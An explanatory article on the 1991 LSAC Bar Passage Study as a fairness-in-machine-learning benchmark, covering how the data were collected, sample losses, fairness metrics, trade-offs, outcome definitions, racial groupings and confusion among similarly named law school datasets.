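# Fairness and accuracy on the law school bar-passage data: race, proxy features and the limits of the records

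## What is this data, and what do fairness researchers ask of it?

The Bar Passage Study (BPS) contains records on students who entered US law schools in autumn 1991. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), the nonprofit that runs the law school entrance test, followed these students through their degrees and on to the bar exam, the state-run licensing exam that most law graduates must pass before they can practise. *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* (Wightman, 1998) reported that 94.8 percent of the 23,086 participants eventually passed. The rate was 96.7 percent for white students and 77.6 percent for Black students.

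Most computer scientists who use the records today do so to test methods of fair classification rather than to study law schools. Fair classification is a branch of machine learning concerned with whether a model that sorts people into classes (here "will pass" and "will fail") treats different groups alike. In this case the groups are racial, so race is the "protected attribute", the characteristic across which researchers compare the model's behaviour.

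### From application to licence

Law is a graduate degree in the United States, so applicants normally hold a four-year college degree. Law schools rely heavily on applicants' undergraduate grade-point average (UGPA), usually on a scale up to 4.0, and their score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a standardised test of reading and reasoning. Schools also read essays and letters of recommendation. By 1990 most of them also ran affirmative action programmes, which gave weight to race in order to admit more minority students, as the retired judge Henry Ramsey recounts in the historical introduction to Wightman's report.

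Full-time students finish law school in three years, then take the bar exam in the state where they hope to work. Each state sets its own passing standard, and those who fail can try again. A researcher might therefore want to predict either the first-time pass, which is passing on the first attempt, or the eventual pass, which is passing on any attempt before the study ended.

LSAC paid for the study because of rumours in legal education in the late 1980s that very few graduates of colour passed the bar. Some potential applicants had begun to doubt that a law degree was worth the money, and nobody had national figures to confirm or refute the rumours.

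### One row of the file

Each row describes one unnamed student. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) documents a widely used copy with 20,798 rows and twelve columns. The table below groups those columns by when the information comes into existence.

| What the columns hold | Values | Available |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT score | 11 to 48 | Before admission |
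| UGPA | 1.5 to 4.0 | Before admission |
| Family income | Five brackets | Before admission |
| Sex | Male or female | Before admission |
| Race | Several categories, often merged into white and non-white | Before admission |
| Full-time or part-time study | Two values | At enrolment |
| School cluster, or "tier" | Six groups of schools | At enrolment |
| First-year law grades (two columns) | Standardised average; rank in tenths of the class | After the first year |
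| Later law grades (two columns) | Standardised average; rank in tenths of the class | Near the end of the degree |
| Bar exam result | Pass or fail | After graduation |

A typical student in this file has an LSAT score of 37 and a UGPA of 3.2, the medians that *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) reports for a slightly larger copy. Half of the LSAT scores in that copy lie between 33 and 41. The scores are on an older scale that stopped at 48; today's runs from 120 to 180. The file records a school cluster instead of the school's name. Wightman formed the six clusters by grouping schools similar in size, cost, selectivity and four other respects.

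Law school grades are useful for predicting who will pass the bar, but applicants don't have any yet, as the last column of the table shows. A model that relies on them therefore can't help a school decide whom to admit, though it could perhaps help the school decide which of its students need extra teaching.

### How the records reached machine learning

The data might have stayed within legal education without Richard Sander, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In November 2004, he published an article in the *Stanford Law Review* that used the BPS to argue that affirmative action hurts the Black law students it is meant to help. The argument spread beyond universities into the national press, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Review Article Sparks Controversy*. Sander also put a copy of the data online for anyone to download.

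*Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (Bechavod and Ligett, 2017), an early fairness paper to use the records, cites Sander's page at UCLA in a footnote. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues tested their own method on data from the same study in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). More copies then appeared. *Fair Classification via Transformer Neural Networks* (2022) lists the dataset's source as the database of Project SEAPHE, a research project on admissions preferences, while Le Quy and colleagues keep a cleaned version on GitHub. The COMBO software package includes a 39-column version titled *Example data from The Law School Admissions Council's National Bar Passage Study*. Researchers were still using the data in June 2026, when *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* sampled 1,000 students from it to test a method for ranking people.

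Everyone in the file had already been admitted to a law school, and it holds nothing about rejected applicants. It is therefore wrong to call it the "Admissions Dataset", as Bechavod and Ligett call their copy, or to say that it contains law school admission records, as Le Quy and colleagues do.

### The usual task

A typical experiment goes as follows. The researcher splits the students at random into a training set and a test set, and fits a model to the training set that predicts "pass" or "fail" from the other columns. The researcher then runs the model on the test set, whose bar results the model has not seen, and counts its mistakes separately for each racial group. (There are variants. Some papers predict law school grades instead of the bar result.)

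Agarwal and colleagues note that when a protected attribute such as race is removed from the data, the remaining features can still indicate it. A feature that does this is called a proxy feature, and their example is a postal code in a loan application. If LSAT scores or family incomes differ between racial groups, a model that isn't given race can still produce different predictions for each group.

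Four measures recur in this literature, and a small example makes them easier to follow. Imagine 100 law graduates, 80 in group A and 20 in group B. In group A, 72 pass the bar exam (90 percent). In group B, 15 pass (75 percent). A model makes these predictions:

| | Model predicts pass | Model predicts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, passed | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Group A, failed | 6 | 2 | 8 |
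| Group B, passed | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Group B, failed | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Everyone | 92 | 8 | 100 |

In the formulas below, Y is the true result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), Ŷ is the model's prediction, and G is the student's group. The vertical bar means "among", so P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A for whom the model predicts a pass.

**Accuracy** is the share of correct predictions:

accuracy = P(Ŷ = Y)

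The model gets 72 + 2 + 12 + 3 = 89 people right, for an accuracy of 89 percent.

**Demographic parity** requires the model to predict "pass" equally often in every group. The demographic parity difference measures how far it falls short:

demographic parity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Here the model predicts a pass for 78 of 80 people in group A (97.5 percent) and 14 of 20 in group B (70 percent), a difference of 27.5 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues compare demographic parity to the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Parity is stricter, but this model would fail both standards, since 70 is about 72 percent of 97.5.

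**Equalized odds** brings in the true results. It requires the model to predict "pass" equally often in both groups among those who passed, and again among those who failed. That gives two gaps:

gap among those who passed = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = 1)

gap among those who failed = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = 0)

Among those who passed, the model correctly predicts a pass for all 72 people in group A but only 12 of 15 in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Among those who failed, it wrongly predicts a pass for 6 of 8 in group A and 2 of 5 in group B, a gap of 35 percentage points.

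Those last mistakes are false positives. The word "positive" causes confusion because in the best-known fairness dataset, on criminal defendants, a positive prediction means that the person will reoffend. On the bar data, a positive is a pass, so a false positive is someone who fails after the model predicted a pass. If a school used the predictions to award places, a false positive would benefit the applicant, and group A gets that benefit nearly twice as often as group B. A false negative is someone who passes after the model predicted failure. All three false negatives in the example are in group B.

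Comparing equalized odds figures between papers takes care, because the same predictions can produce different figures depending on the definition. Le Quy and colleagues add the two gaps together, which would give 55 points here. Another common convention is to report only the larger gap, 35 points. Agarwal and colleagues measure each group's distance from the rate for the whole population, which makes the worst violation about 21.5 points.

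**Calibration** applies to models that give a probability rather than a bare "pass" or "fail". Writing S for that probability, a model is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and every group g

Among people to whom the model gives a 90 percent chance of passing, about 90 percent should pass in each group. As a rough check, the table shows that of the 92 people the model predicts will pass, 84 (91 percent) do. The rate is 92 percent in group A and 86 percent in group B, so a predicted pass is somewhat less reliable for group B.

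*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) applies logistic regression, a standard method that converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, to the bar data. The model predicts eventual passage from LSAT score, UGPA, socioeconomic status, gender and race. It is well calibrated for Black and Hispanic students across a range of predicted probabilities. For white students it is well calibrated only above a predicted probability of roughly 90 percent, but about 97 percent of white students are above that level.

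### Why a perfect predictor fails demographic parity

Suppose a model predicted all 100 results correctly. It would predict a pass for 90 percent of group A and 75 percent of group B, the shares that actually passed. Both equalized odds gaps would be zero, but the demographic parity difference would be 15 points. On any dataset, a perfect model's parity difference equals the difference in pass rates. In the copy that Le Quy and colleagues describe, 92.1 percent of white students and 72.3 percent of non-white students passed, so a perfect model would have a parity difference of 19.8 points.

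To reach parity, the perfect model would have to make mistakes. It would make the fewest by predicting a pass for three people in group B who will fail, which raises that group's share of predicted passes to 18 of 20, or 90 percent. Lowering group A's share to 75 percent instead would mean predicting failure for 12 people who will pass.

Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a known flaw of demographic parity. They also note that a model can satisfy parity by predicting carefully for one group and at random for the other, as long as it predicts passing at the same rate for both. Equalized odds avoids both problems, but it treats the bar result as the correct outcome for each person, and someone who suspects that the exam itself disadvantages some groups has little reason to accept that. The BPS data cannot show whether it does, because Wightman collected no information on what the exams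 contained. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on how far one trusts the exam.

When two groups pass the bar at different rates, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot be calibrated for both groups and also have the same false positive and false negative rates in both. Bechavod and Ligett credit this result to two 2017 papers, one by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan and the other by Chouldechova.

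### What a trade-off curve shows

A fairness-accuracy trade-off exists when a model can become fairer, by the researcher's chosen measure, only by making more mistakes. The simplest example is the constant classifier, which predicts "pass" for everyone. On the 100 invented graduates it is right 87 times, against 89 for the original model. Its demographic parity difference and both equalized odds gaps are zero because it treats all 100 people identically, but for the same reason it cannot tell who will pass from who will fail. Readers should be wary of perfect scores on these fairness measures whenever most people pass, because a model like this can achieve them with little loss of accuracy.

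Suppose a fair coin toss decides, for each graduate, whether to use the original model or the constant classifier. On average this produces 12 mistakes and a parity difference of 13.75 points, halfway between the two models' results. Weighting the coin differently gives the other points on the straight line between those results. Since the coin requires no training, a fairness method is worth using only if it makes fewer mistakes than the coin at the same parity difference.

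Researchers usually trace the curve by changing how much the training process cares about fairness. Bechavod and Ligett start from this quantity, which they want to make as small as possible:

error rate + d₁ × (gap in false positive rates) + d₂ × (gap in false negative rates)

The weights d₁ and d₂ determine the size of the penalty for unfairness. Counts of mistakes are hard to minimise directly, so in training Bechavod and Ligett substitute a smoother penalty, based on the average distance of each group's members from the model's dividing line between "pass" and "fail". They begin with a penalty weight of zero, which is ordinary logistic regression, then raise the weight in steps and retrain each time. After each round, they measure accuracy and the pair of gaps on the test set, and they plot these results to form the curve.

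Agarwal and colleagues instead set a limit on the gap and look for the model with the fewest errors within that limit. Their algorithm trains a series of ordinary classifiers, and after each round it gives more weight to whichever mistakes are pushing the gap over the limit. The final model chooses among those classifiers at random, like the coin toss above, except that the algorithm chooses both the classifiers and their probabilities. Tightening the limit step by step again produces a curve.

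A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other available model is both more accurate and fairer. Only a model already on the frontier has to trade accuracy against fairness. Many models in use are not on it, and *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) found this for property tax. US counties tend to overvalue cheap houses and undervalue expensive ones, so the owners of cheap houses pay more than their share. Smith and colleagues used 26 million house sales to simulate better valuation models. When extra information about a property made valuations more accurate, it also made them fairer in more than 99 percent of cases. Their measure of fairness compares owners of cheap and expensive houses rather than racial groups, and a perfectly accurate valuation satisfies it. Perfectly accurate predictions on the bar data, however, would violate demographic parity, because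 the groups in the file pass at different rates.

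## How were the records collected, and who is missing?

By the late 1980s, critics were using rumours about bar results to argue for ending affirmative action. They claimed that most students admitted under special programmes failed out of law school or failed the bar after graduating, so schools were wasting places on them. Judge Ramsey, who chaired the study's working group, recalls in his introduction to Wightman's report that the critics' evidence was nearly always anecdotal. In 1988, a New York legal newspaper reported a common assumption that about 30 percent of minority candidates passed at the first attempt. Researchers had studied the question reliably only in California and New Mexico, and most state examiners would not release individual results to outsiders.

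LSAC's Minority Affairs Committee recommended a national study in 1988, and the trustees agreed to fund it the following year. The study cost four million dollars, according to *A Forked River Runs Through Law School* (Clydesdale, 2004), a sociologist's reanalysis of the data. Ramsey openly says that supporters of affirmative action wanted data to defend it. This motive is a reason to read the report's policy conclusions with some care, but the grades and exam results came from law schools and state examiners.

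LSAC invited all 172 law schools approved by the American Bar Association (ABA) on the US mainland to take part, and 163 agreed. In autumn 1991 these schools gave their new students a consent form and a questionnaire about their background, finances and expectations. If a student signed the form, LSAC could collect their grades from the school and their exam results from the states, which it matched by Social Security number. LSAC followed each graduate until they passed a bar exam or five sittings had gone by, which took about two years.

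LSAC also sent follow-up questionnaires to 6,758 of the students, at 90 schools. It chose every minority participant at those schools and an equal number of white participants. Anyone using the follow-up answers therefore has to apply LSAC's weights to make the racial proportions resemble those of the class.

### From 40,000 entrants to 23,103 results

| Stage | Students | Share of previous stage |
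|---|---|---|
| Entered an ABA-approved law school in autumn 1991 | about 40,000 | |
| Returned the questionnaire | 29,234 | 73% |
| Signed the consent form | 27,478 | 94% |
| Graduated before the study ended | 24,814 | 90% |
| Had a bar exam result that LSAC could find | 23,103 | 93% |

The people in the last row make up about 58 percent of the entering class. Race is missing for 17 of them, so Wightman's pass rates by race cover 23,086 people.

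The largest loss came at the start, when nearly 11,000 students did not return a questionnaire. Another 1,756 returned one but did not sign the consent form. Wightman cites an earlier LSAC analysis which found that the remaining participants represented the class without bias. Clydesdale's figures, which are weighted to represent the whole class, are consistent with that finding. In them, Black students make up 7.1 percent of entrants, compared with 6.8 percent of participants. But nobody collected law school grades or exam results for the students who did not take part, so we cannot tell whether they did worse.

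Another 2,664 participants have no record of graduating. Their schools confirmed that 2,431 had dropped out, while 113 were still enrolled in autumn 1996. Most of the other 120 had transferred to a school outside the study. The schools did not say which dropouts they had dismissed for poor grades and which had left by choice.

Clydesdale found that 12.4 percent of Black students left during the first year, compared with 5.5 percent of white students. Black students made up 6.8 percent of participants, 6.1 percent of graduates and 5.9 percent of those with exam results, so most of the decline happened before the exam.

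LSAC could find no bar result for 1,711 graduates. Some presumably never took the exam, and others may have failed it in a state that did not report failures, but the data do not show which graduates fall into each category. Black graduates were 7.8 percent of this group. The group had the same average undergraduate GPA as the graduates with results and nearly the same LSAT scores, but its first-year law grades were about a quarter of a standard deviation lower (standard deviation measures how widely grades spread around their average).

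Wightman considered that difference too small to matter, citing a minimum of 2 standard deviations. This is probably a misprint for 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect, which the 0.27 gap in grades exceeds. Students with weaker grades are more likely to fail, so the true pass rate is probably somewhat below the reported 94.8 percent. If all 1,711 had taken the exam and failed, it would be 88 percent. Clydesdale describes the published rates as slightly inflated.

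### What happened to the people who entered

The losses matter most to anyone estimating a new student's chances. In *The Real Impact of Eliminating Affirmative Action in American Law Schools*, Chambers, Clydesdale and colleagues (2005) report that about 43 percent of the Black students who entered in 1991, and 17 percent of the white students, either did not graduate or did not pass a bar exam within two years of graduation. They take both numbers from Sander's 2004 article, whose conclusions they dispute, so the two sides agree on these figures.

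Clydesdale's counts of participants and Wightman's counts of graduates and exam results show where the 43 percent comes from:

| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| No graduation recorded | 372 (20%) | 1,939 (9%) |
| Graduated, no bar result found | 134 (7%) | 1,386 (6%) |
| Took the exam, no pass recorded | 306 (16%) | 641 (3%) |
| Passed | 1,062 (57%) | 18,644 (82%) |
| Total | 1,874 | 22,610 |

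A file of exam takers contains only the third and fourth rows. It omits more than half of the Black students without a recorded pass and most of the white students without one. The 43 percent includes people who were still studying and graduates who may never have wanted to practise law, so it is not a failure rate.

The same counts can be written as a chain of probabilities:

P(pass | entered) = P(graduated | entered) × P(result found | graduated) × P(pass | result found)

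For Black participants this is 0.80 × 0.91 × 0.78 = 0.57. For white participants it is 0.91 × 0.93 × 0.97 = 0.82. A model trained on exam takers estimates only the last factor. That may suit a school deciding which final-year students need help with the exam, but the estimate is too high for students just starting law school, especially Black students. Clydesdale's weighted figures are 57 passes per 100 Black entrants and 83 per 100 white entrants, a gap of 26 points, compared with 19 among exam takers. Clydesdale also notes that Wightman's report never gives the pass rate per entrant.

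The same problem affects students with weak test scores and grades, whatever their race. Rothstein and Yoon (2006), in *Mismatch in Law School*, found that only a little over half of entrants in the bottom tenth on admission credentials passed the bar within five and a half years of starting. Students from that tenth who appear in a file of exam takers have already finished law school, so they are unlikely to be typical of entrants with the same credentials.

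### What the study counts as a pass

Fourteen states declined to supply bar results. Some had no interest in the study's questions or distrusted how others would use the data, and some believed they could not share results even with the student's permission. LSAC instead used information from law schools and the states' published lists of successful candidates. For 967 students, those lists are the only source.

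Lists of passers can cause two errors. First, someone who failed once and then passed may look like a first-time passer. Wightman checked for this by comparing graduation dates with exam dates and found only 64 people, less than 0.3 percent of the sample, whose first recorded exam came later than expected. Second, someone who failed in one of these states and never passed may not appear at all, which makes this error harder to check. Clydesdale notes that restricting the analysis to the 36 cooperating states might have been better, but LSAC had removed the state identifiers and destroyed the confidential records, so this is no longer possible.

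The study counts a pass in any one state as a pass. Wightman chose this rule because the study was about entry to the profession, which requires only one licence. A graduate who failed in New York but passed in New Jersey at the same sitting therefore appears only as a New Jersey pass. Such double applications were common enough to matter, with 2,080 participants passing in more than one state at their first sitting, nearly all of them in the Northeast. The study's first-time pass rates tend to be higher than those the states published, partly because of this rule and partly because the states also test graduates of foreign and unapproved law schools, whom the study left out.

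The "fail" label also covers people with different histories. Of the 1,202 people who never passed during the study, 635 took the exam once and did not try again. These 635 include nearly 11 percent of all Black exam takers but only about 2 percent of white ones, mostly because a larger share of Black candidates failed the first time. Among those who failed the first time, 28 percent of Black candidates and 24 percent of white candidates made no second attempt. Part-time students, who take longer to graduate, also had fewer chances to pass before data collection closed.

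### How the study made grades comparable

Law schools use different grading scales, so Wightman first converted each student's final average to a position within their own school:

standardised grade = (student's average − school average) ÷ school's standard deviation

A grade of 0 means average for that school, and −1 means one standard deviation below average. The conversion removes differences in grading scales, but it also hides how strong the competition was at each school, so an average student at a highly selective school and an average student at the least selective one both score 0.

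Wightman then tried to put some of the difference back. Using all the students together, Wightman fitted an equation that predicts the standardised grade from LSAT score and UGPA. The average prediction for each school became a correction, which Wightman added to the grade of every student there:

adjusted grade = standardised grade + school's average predicted grade

Suppose two students at different schools each have a standardised grade of −0.5. If the average prediction is 0.1 at the first student's school and −0.2 at the second's, their adjusted grades are −0.4 and −0.7.

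The correction is probably too small, as Wightman acknowledged it might be. Every school's average standardised grade is 0, however strong its students are, so an equation fitted to these grades will tend to understate how much differences in LSAT scores between schools matter.

According to Clydesdale, the released data contain only grades standardised within each school. Clydesdale sees this as an advantage because adjusted grades already incorporate LSAT scores and UGPA, which makes it awkward to test how well those two measures predict law school grades. The disadvantage is that a model comparing the released grades across schools treats middling students at all schools as the same.

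### How the six clusters were made

Wightman used clusters because LSAC had promised not to identify individual schools, and many schools had too few minority students to analyse separately. The clusters were based on size, cost, selectivity, student-faculty ratio, minority share of students, median LSAT score and median UGPA. The procedure started with each school as its own group and repeatedly merged the two most similar groups until six remained. It then moved any school that was closer to the centre of a different group into that group.

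| Cluster | LSAT | UGPA | Tuition | Minority students | Exam takers in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1 | 3.50 | $13,659 | 20% | 2,103 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 3.34 | $11,153 | 19% | 4,276 |
| 3 | 37.7 | 3.29 | $3,481 | 15% | 6,228 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 3.09 | $11,428 | 12% | 7,948 |
| 5 | 32.3 | 3.05 | $6,141 | 8% | 1,812 |
| 6 | 29.3 | 2.86 | $3,136 | 58% | 624 |

Wightman formed the six clusters first and then numbered them by LSAT score, so they are not steps on a single scale of quality. Cluster 3 consists almost entirely of inexpensive public schools, while nearly all the schools in cluster 4 are private and charge about three times as much. Wightman also used the minority share of students to form the clusters, so the tier column contains some information about race.

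### The exam was harder to pass in some places

Each state sets its own exam and passing standard, so a "fail" can mean different things in different states. Wightman compared ten regions using a logistic regression that held LSAT score and adjusted law school grades equal. For comparable candidates taking their first exam, the odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) were about twice as high in the Midwest and the Great Lakes states as in the Northeast.

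The odds were lowest in the West, but the report gives inconsistent figures. In the text, the odds in the Far West (California, Nevada and Hawaii) are 0.40 of those in the Northeast. In the regression table, the figure for the Far West is 0.55, and 0.40 is the figure for the Northwest (Alaska, Oregon and Washington). The text appears to use the wrong row, since the table's coefficient for the Far West, −0.597, corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.55.

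If a candidate has a 90 percent chance of passing in the Northeast, the table implies that a candidate with the same scores and grades would have about an 83 percent chance in the Far West and a 95 percent chance in the Midwest. These differences may partly reflect how candidates prepared, which the model did not account for.

Region matters for comparisons between racial groups because the groups took the exam in different places. About 37 percent of Asian American and 34 percent of Mexican American exam takers took their first exam in the Far West, compared with 11 percent of white exam takers. The twelve-column copy that Le Quy and colleagues describe has no column for region. In a model trained on it, the difficulty of the California exam can therefore appear as a difference between Asian American and white candidates.

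## Which file, outcome and racial grouping does a study use?

Researchers who test a method on "the law school dataset" may be using any of three unrelated files: the BPS, a set of law school applications from the mid-2000s, or a set of results that applicants posted on a website. Studies that use the BPS also differ in the outcome they predict and in how they group students by race. These choices determine how large the racial gap is before anyone trains a model. In Wightman's figures, the gap in pass rates ranges from 11.4 to 30.5 percentage points depending on them.

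### Three files with one name

The applications come from Project SEAPHE, which some researchers also name as their source for the BPS. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) describes more than 100,000 applications to 25 law schools, from the 2005 and 2006 admission cycles and in some cases 2007. Each row gives the school, the year, the applicant's LSAT score, UGPA, race and gender, and whether the applicant lived in the school's state. The outcome is whether the school admitted the applicant, and the file contains no bar exam results.

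Balunović and colleagues nevertheless credit the file to Wightman, whose report came out about seven years before the first of these applications. They probably confused two datasets from the same distributor. Le Quy and colleagues make the opposite mistake, describing their copy of the BPS as admission records. The documentation for bnRep's *lawschool*, a statistical model fitted to that copy, repeats the description.

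*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) correctly names the SEAPHE file as its source. It describes the file as covering 124,557 individuals from all the public law schools in the United States, but both parts of that description are doubtful. The country has far more public law schools than the 25 in the file, and each row is an application rather than a person, so someone who applied to five of the schools presumably appears five times. Because the file has no applicant identifier, a researcher cannot prevent the same person from appearing in both the training set and the test set, which could make a model look more accurate than it is.

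The two files also support different conclusions, because the BPS outcome is a student's exam result and the SEAPHE outcome is a school's decision. A model that predicts the SEAPHE outcomes perfectly only reproduces the schools' decisions, including whatever weight they gave to race. The file has no later results that could show whether the schools chose well.

Most people in the BPS pass, but 74 percent of the applications in the SEAPHE file ended in rejection, so a classifier that always predicts the most common outcome would reject everyone. The racial gap is also smaller than in the BPS. In the data that Balunović and colleagues used for training, schools admitted 28.5 percent of white applicants and 21.6 percent of non-white applicants, a difference of 6.9 points.

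Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, used a version of the SEAPHE file with 65,535 rows, probably because someone had opened the file in an old spreadsheet format and lost the remaining 59,022 applications, 47 percent of the total. Older versions of Microsoft Excel could hold 65,536 rows in a sheet, which leaves exactly 65,535 after a row of column names. Buyl and colleagues do not mention a cut, so this is an inference. But the full file must have more than 65,535 rows, because Balunović and colleagues still had 86,022 applications after removing incomplete rows.

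The effect of the cut depends on the order of the rows. If the file lists one school after another, the short version is missing whole schools. The share of applicants admitted is similar, at 24.8 percent in the short version and about 26 percent in the full one, but the two versions could still differ more in which schools or applicants they include.

A third file comes from MyLSN, a collection of results that applicants posted on a free website to help others judge their chances. *Few-Shot Fairness* (Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the "Law School dataset" in testing whether language models make fairer predictions when the prompt contains a definition of fairness. The file has 19,789 complete rows from 2013 to 2019. Applicants who post their results may not be typical, and they may misreport them.

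Chhikara and colleagues gave the models twelve applications at a time, with three accepted and three rejected applicants from each racial group. A perfect predictor would satisfy demographic parity on these batches, but not on the BPS. Results from the batches are therefore not comparable with results from the BPS, even though both appear under the name "Law School".

| | BPS | SEAPHE applications | MyLSN applications |
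|---|---|---|---|
| One row is | A student who took the bar exam | An application to one school | An application to one school, as the applicant reported it |
| Period | Entered law school in 1991 | 2005 to 2007 | 2013 to 2019 |
| Rows | 20,798 or 20,800 in the copies described below | 124,557 in full; 86,022 or 65,535 in some studies | 19,789 |
| Outcome | Usually the bar exam result | Admitted or not | Accepted or not |
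| LSAT scale | Up to 48 | 120 to 180 | 120 to 180 |

A dataset's name often does not identify the file. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026), for example, uses the name "Law school entrance" dataset, which could describe any of the three. The row count can also mislead, because the MyLSN file is nearly the same size as common copies of the BPS. The LSAT scores are a better guide. A score above 48 means the file is not the BPS, unless someone has rescaled the scores.

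### Copies of the Bar Passage Study

Wightman had bar results for 23,103 people, but the copies in circulation are usually smaller. Le Quy and colleagues' copy has 20,798 rows. Another copy, *law.school.admissions*, comes with the fairml package for the statistical language R and has 20,800 rows according to its documentation. The bnRep package provides a network of probabilities estimated from Le Quy and colleagues' copy, without the rows themselves. In that network, LSAT scores are either "37 or below" or "above 37" and race is either "white" or "non-white", so a researcher who generates data from it cannot recover the separate racial groups.

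No column in Le Quy and colleagues' copy has missing values, so whoever prepared it probably deleted students with incomplete records. If all its rows come from the 23,086 people in Wightman's tables by race, the copy lacks 9 percent of the white exam takers and 13 percent of the non-white ones. About 15 percent of the missing students failed their first exam, compared with 11 percent of those who remain. The deletions therefore removed a somewhat larger share of the students whom fairness researchers most want to study, but they changed the pass rates by less than half a percentage point.

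The bar result is in a column called "pass_bar", a name that does not distinguish a first-time pass from an eventual pass. Le Quy and colleagues describe it as passing "on the first try". Their figures agree with this description:

| | White | Non-white | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate in Le Quy and colleagues' copy | 92.1% | 72.3% | 89.0% |
| Wightman's first-time pass rate | 91.9% | 71.9% | 88.6% |
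| Wightman's eventual pass rate | 96.7% | 85.3% | 94.8% |

Counting the failures is an even simpler check. The copy contains about 2,290 people who failed, but only 1,202 people in the whole study never passed, so its column cannot record eventual passes unless someone entered missing results as failures. The fairml documentation also describes its bar column as a first-time result, which anyone who loads the data can check with the same count.

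*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* instead uses eventual bar passage as its outcome. Le Quy and colleagues list first-year law school grades as another common target.

The fairml documentation follows a 2018 study by Komiyama and colleagues that predicts UGPA, with age and race as the protected attributes. The predictors include law school grades and the bar result, so the model estimates a student's college average partly from an exam taken years later. This is acceptable only for testing whether an algorithm works. It doesn't match any decision a law school makes, because the school already knows an applicant's UGPA and cannot know the bar result.

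Some studies use sex rather than race as the protected attribute, which leaves very little disparity to correct. On the first exam, 87.5 percent of women and 89.4 percent of men passed, and 94.3 percent of women and 95.2 percent of men eventually passed. Wightman considered these differences too small to matter. Near-equal pass predictions for men and women on the BPS are therefore weak evidence that a fairness method works.

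### First-time or eventual pass

Wightman published both pass rates for eight racial and ethnic groups. "Hispanic" in these tables means Hispanic students other than Mexican Americans and Puerto Ricans.

| Group | Exam takers | First-time pass | Eventual pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19,285 | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Black | 1,368 | 61.4% | 77.6% |
| Asian American | 961 | 80.7% | 91.9% |
| Hispanic | 520 | 74.8% | 89.0% |
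| Mexican American | 398 | 75.9% | 88.4% |
| Other | 319 | 83.1% | 91.5% |
| Puerto Rican | 128 | 69.5% | 79.7% |
| American Indian | 107 | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| All non-white groups | 3,801 | 71.9% | 85.3% |

The last row combines the seven non-white groups above it. Wightman's executive summary gives a slightly lower eventual pass rate for students of colour, 84.7 percent, because it leaves out the 319 students in the "other" category.

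Subtracting the rates gives the gap that a fairness method would start from.

| Comparison | First-time gap | Eventual gap |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 30.5 points | 19.0 points |
| Everyone else and Black | 28.9 points | 18.3 points |
| White and non-white | 20.1 points | 11.4 points |

Suppose one researcher compares white and Black students on the first exam, while another compares white and non-white students on the eventual result. The first starts with a gap of 30.5 points and the second with a gap of 11.4. If each then applies a fairness method and reports a parity difference of 5 points, the first method has removed 25.5 points and the second only 6.4. A reader who isn't told the starting gaps could easily conclude that the two methods work equally well.

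The two outcomes differ because many people pass on a later attempt. Of the 2,626 people of known race who failed their first exam, 1,426 eventually passed, so more than half of the students labelled "fail" in a dataset of first-time results would be labelled "pass" in one that records eventual results. Among those who failed at first, 59 percent of white candidates later passed, compared with 42 percent of Black candidates.

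Using the eventual result makes the racial gap smaller in percentage points, but larger as a ratio of failure rates:

| | Black failure rate | White failure rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exam | 38.6% | 8.1% | 30.5 points | 4.8 |
| Eventual result | 22.4% | 3.3% | 19.0 points | 6.7 |

Both groups' failure rates fall when later attempts count, but the white rate falls by a larger proportion. The difference between the rates shrinks, which can be used to argue that retaking the exam reduces inequality, but their ratio grows, which can be used to argue the opposite. Demographic parity uses the difference, so the eventual result always looks fairer by that measure in this data.

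The result of the four-fifths rule, which divides one group's pass rate by another's, also depends on the outcome used. On the first exam, the Black pass rate is 67 percent of the white rate and the non-white rate is 78 percent, both below the rule's 80 percent standard. On the eventual result, the figures are 80.3 and 88 percent, and both meet it. The rule does not govern the bar exam, but a researcher who applied it to these data could find that they meet the standard or fail it without training a model.

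The right outcome to use depends on the study's purpose. Wightman used eventual passes to measure who could enter the profession, but fitted the study's statistical models to first-time results. A law school that wants to identify students who need help before the exam should predict the first-time result, since a failure delays a graduate's career even if a pass follows. The eventual result is more useful for a study of who becomes a lawyer, although it also depends on who could afford to retake the exam and how long the study followed them.

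The choice also changes how many failures a model can learn from. The first-time data has 2,626 and the eventual data has 1,200. A classifier that predicts a pass for everyone is right 88.6 percent of the time on the first and 94.8 percent on the second. This baseline affects how much accuracy a fairness method appears to lose.

### What the "non-white" category combines

Many researchers merge all the non-white groups because their methods handle only two groups, or because some groups are small. In the merged category, 36 percent of students are Black, 25 percent are Asian American, and the remaining 39 percent are Hispanic, Mexican American, Puerto Rican, American Indian or "other".

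Results differ widely within the non-white group. Among Asian American candidates, 91.9 percent eventually passed, compared with 77.6 percent of Black candidates. That 14.3-point gap is larger than the 11.4-point gap between white and non-white students that the merged data are used to measure. On the first exam, the gap between Asian American and Black candidates was 19.3 points, nearly as large as the 20.1-point gap between white and non-white candidates.

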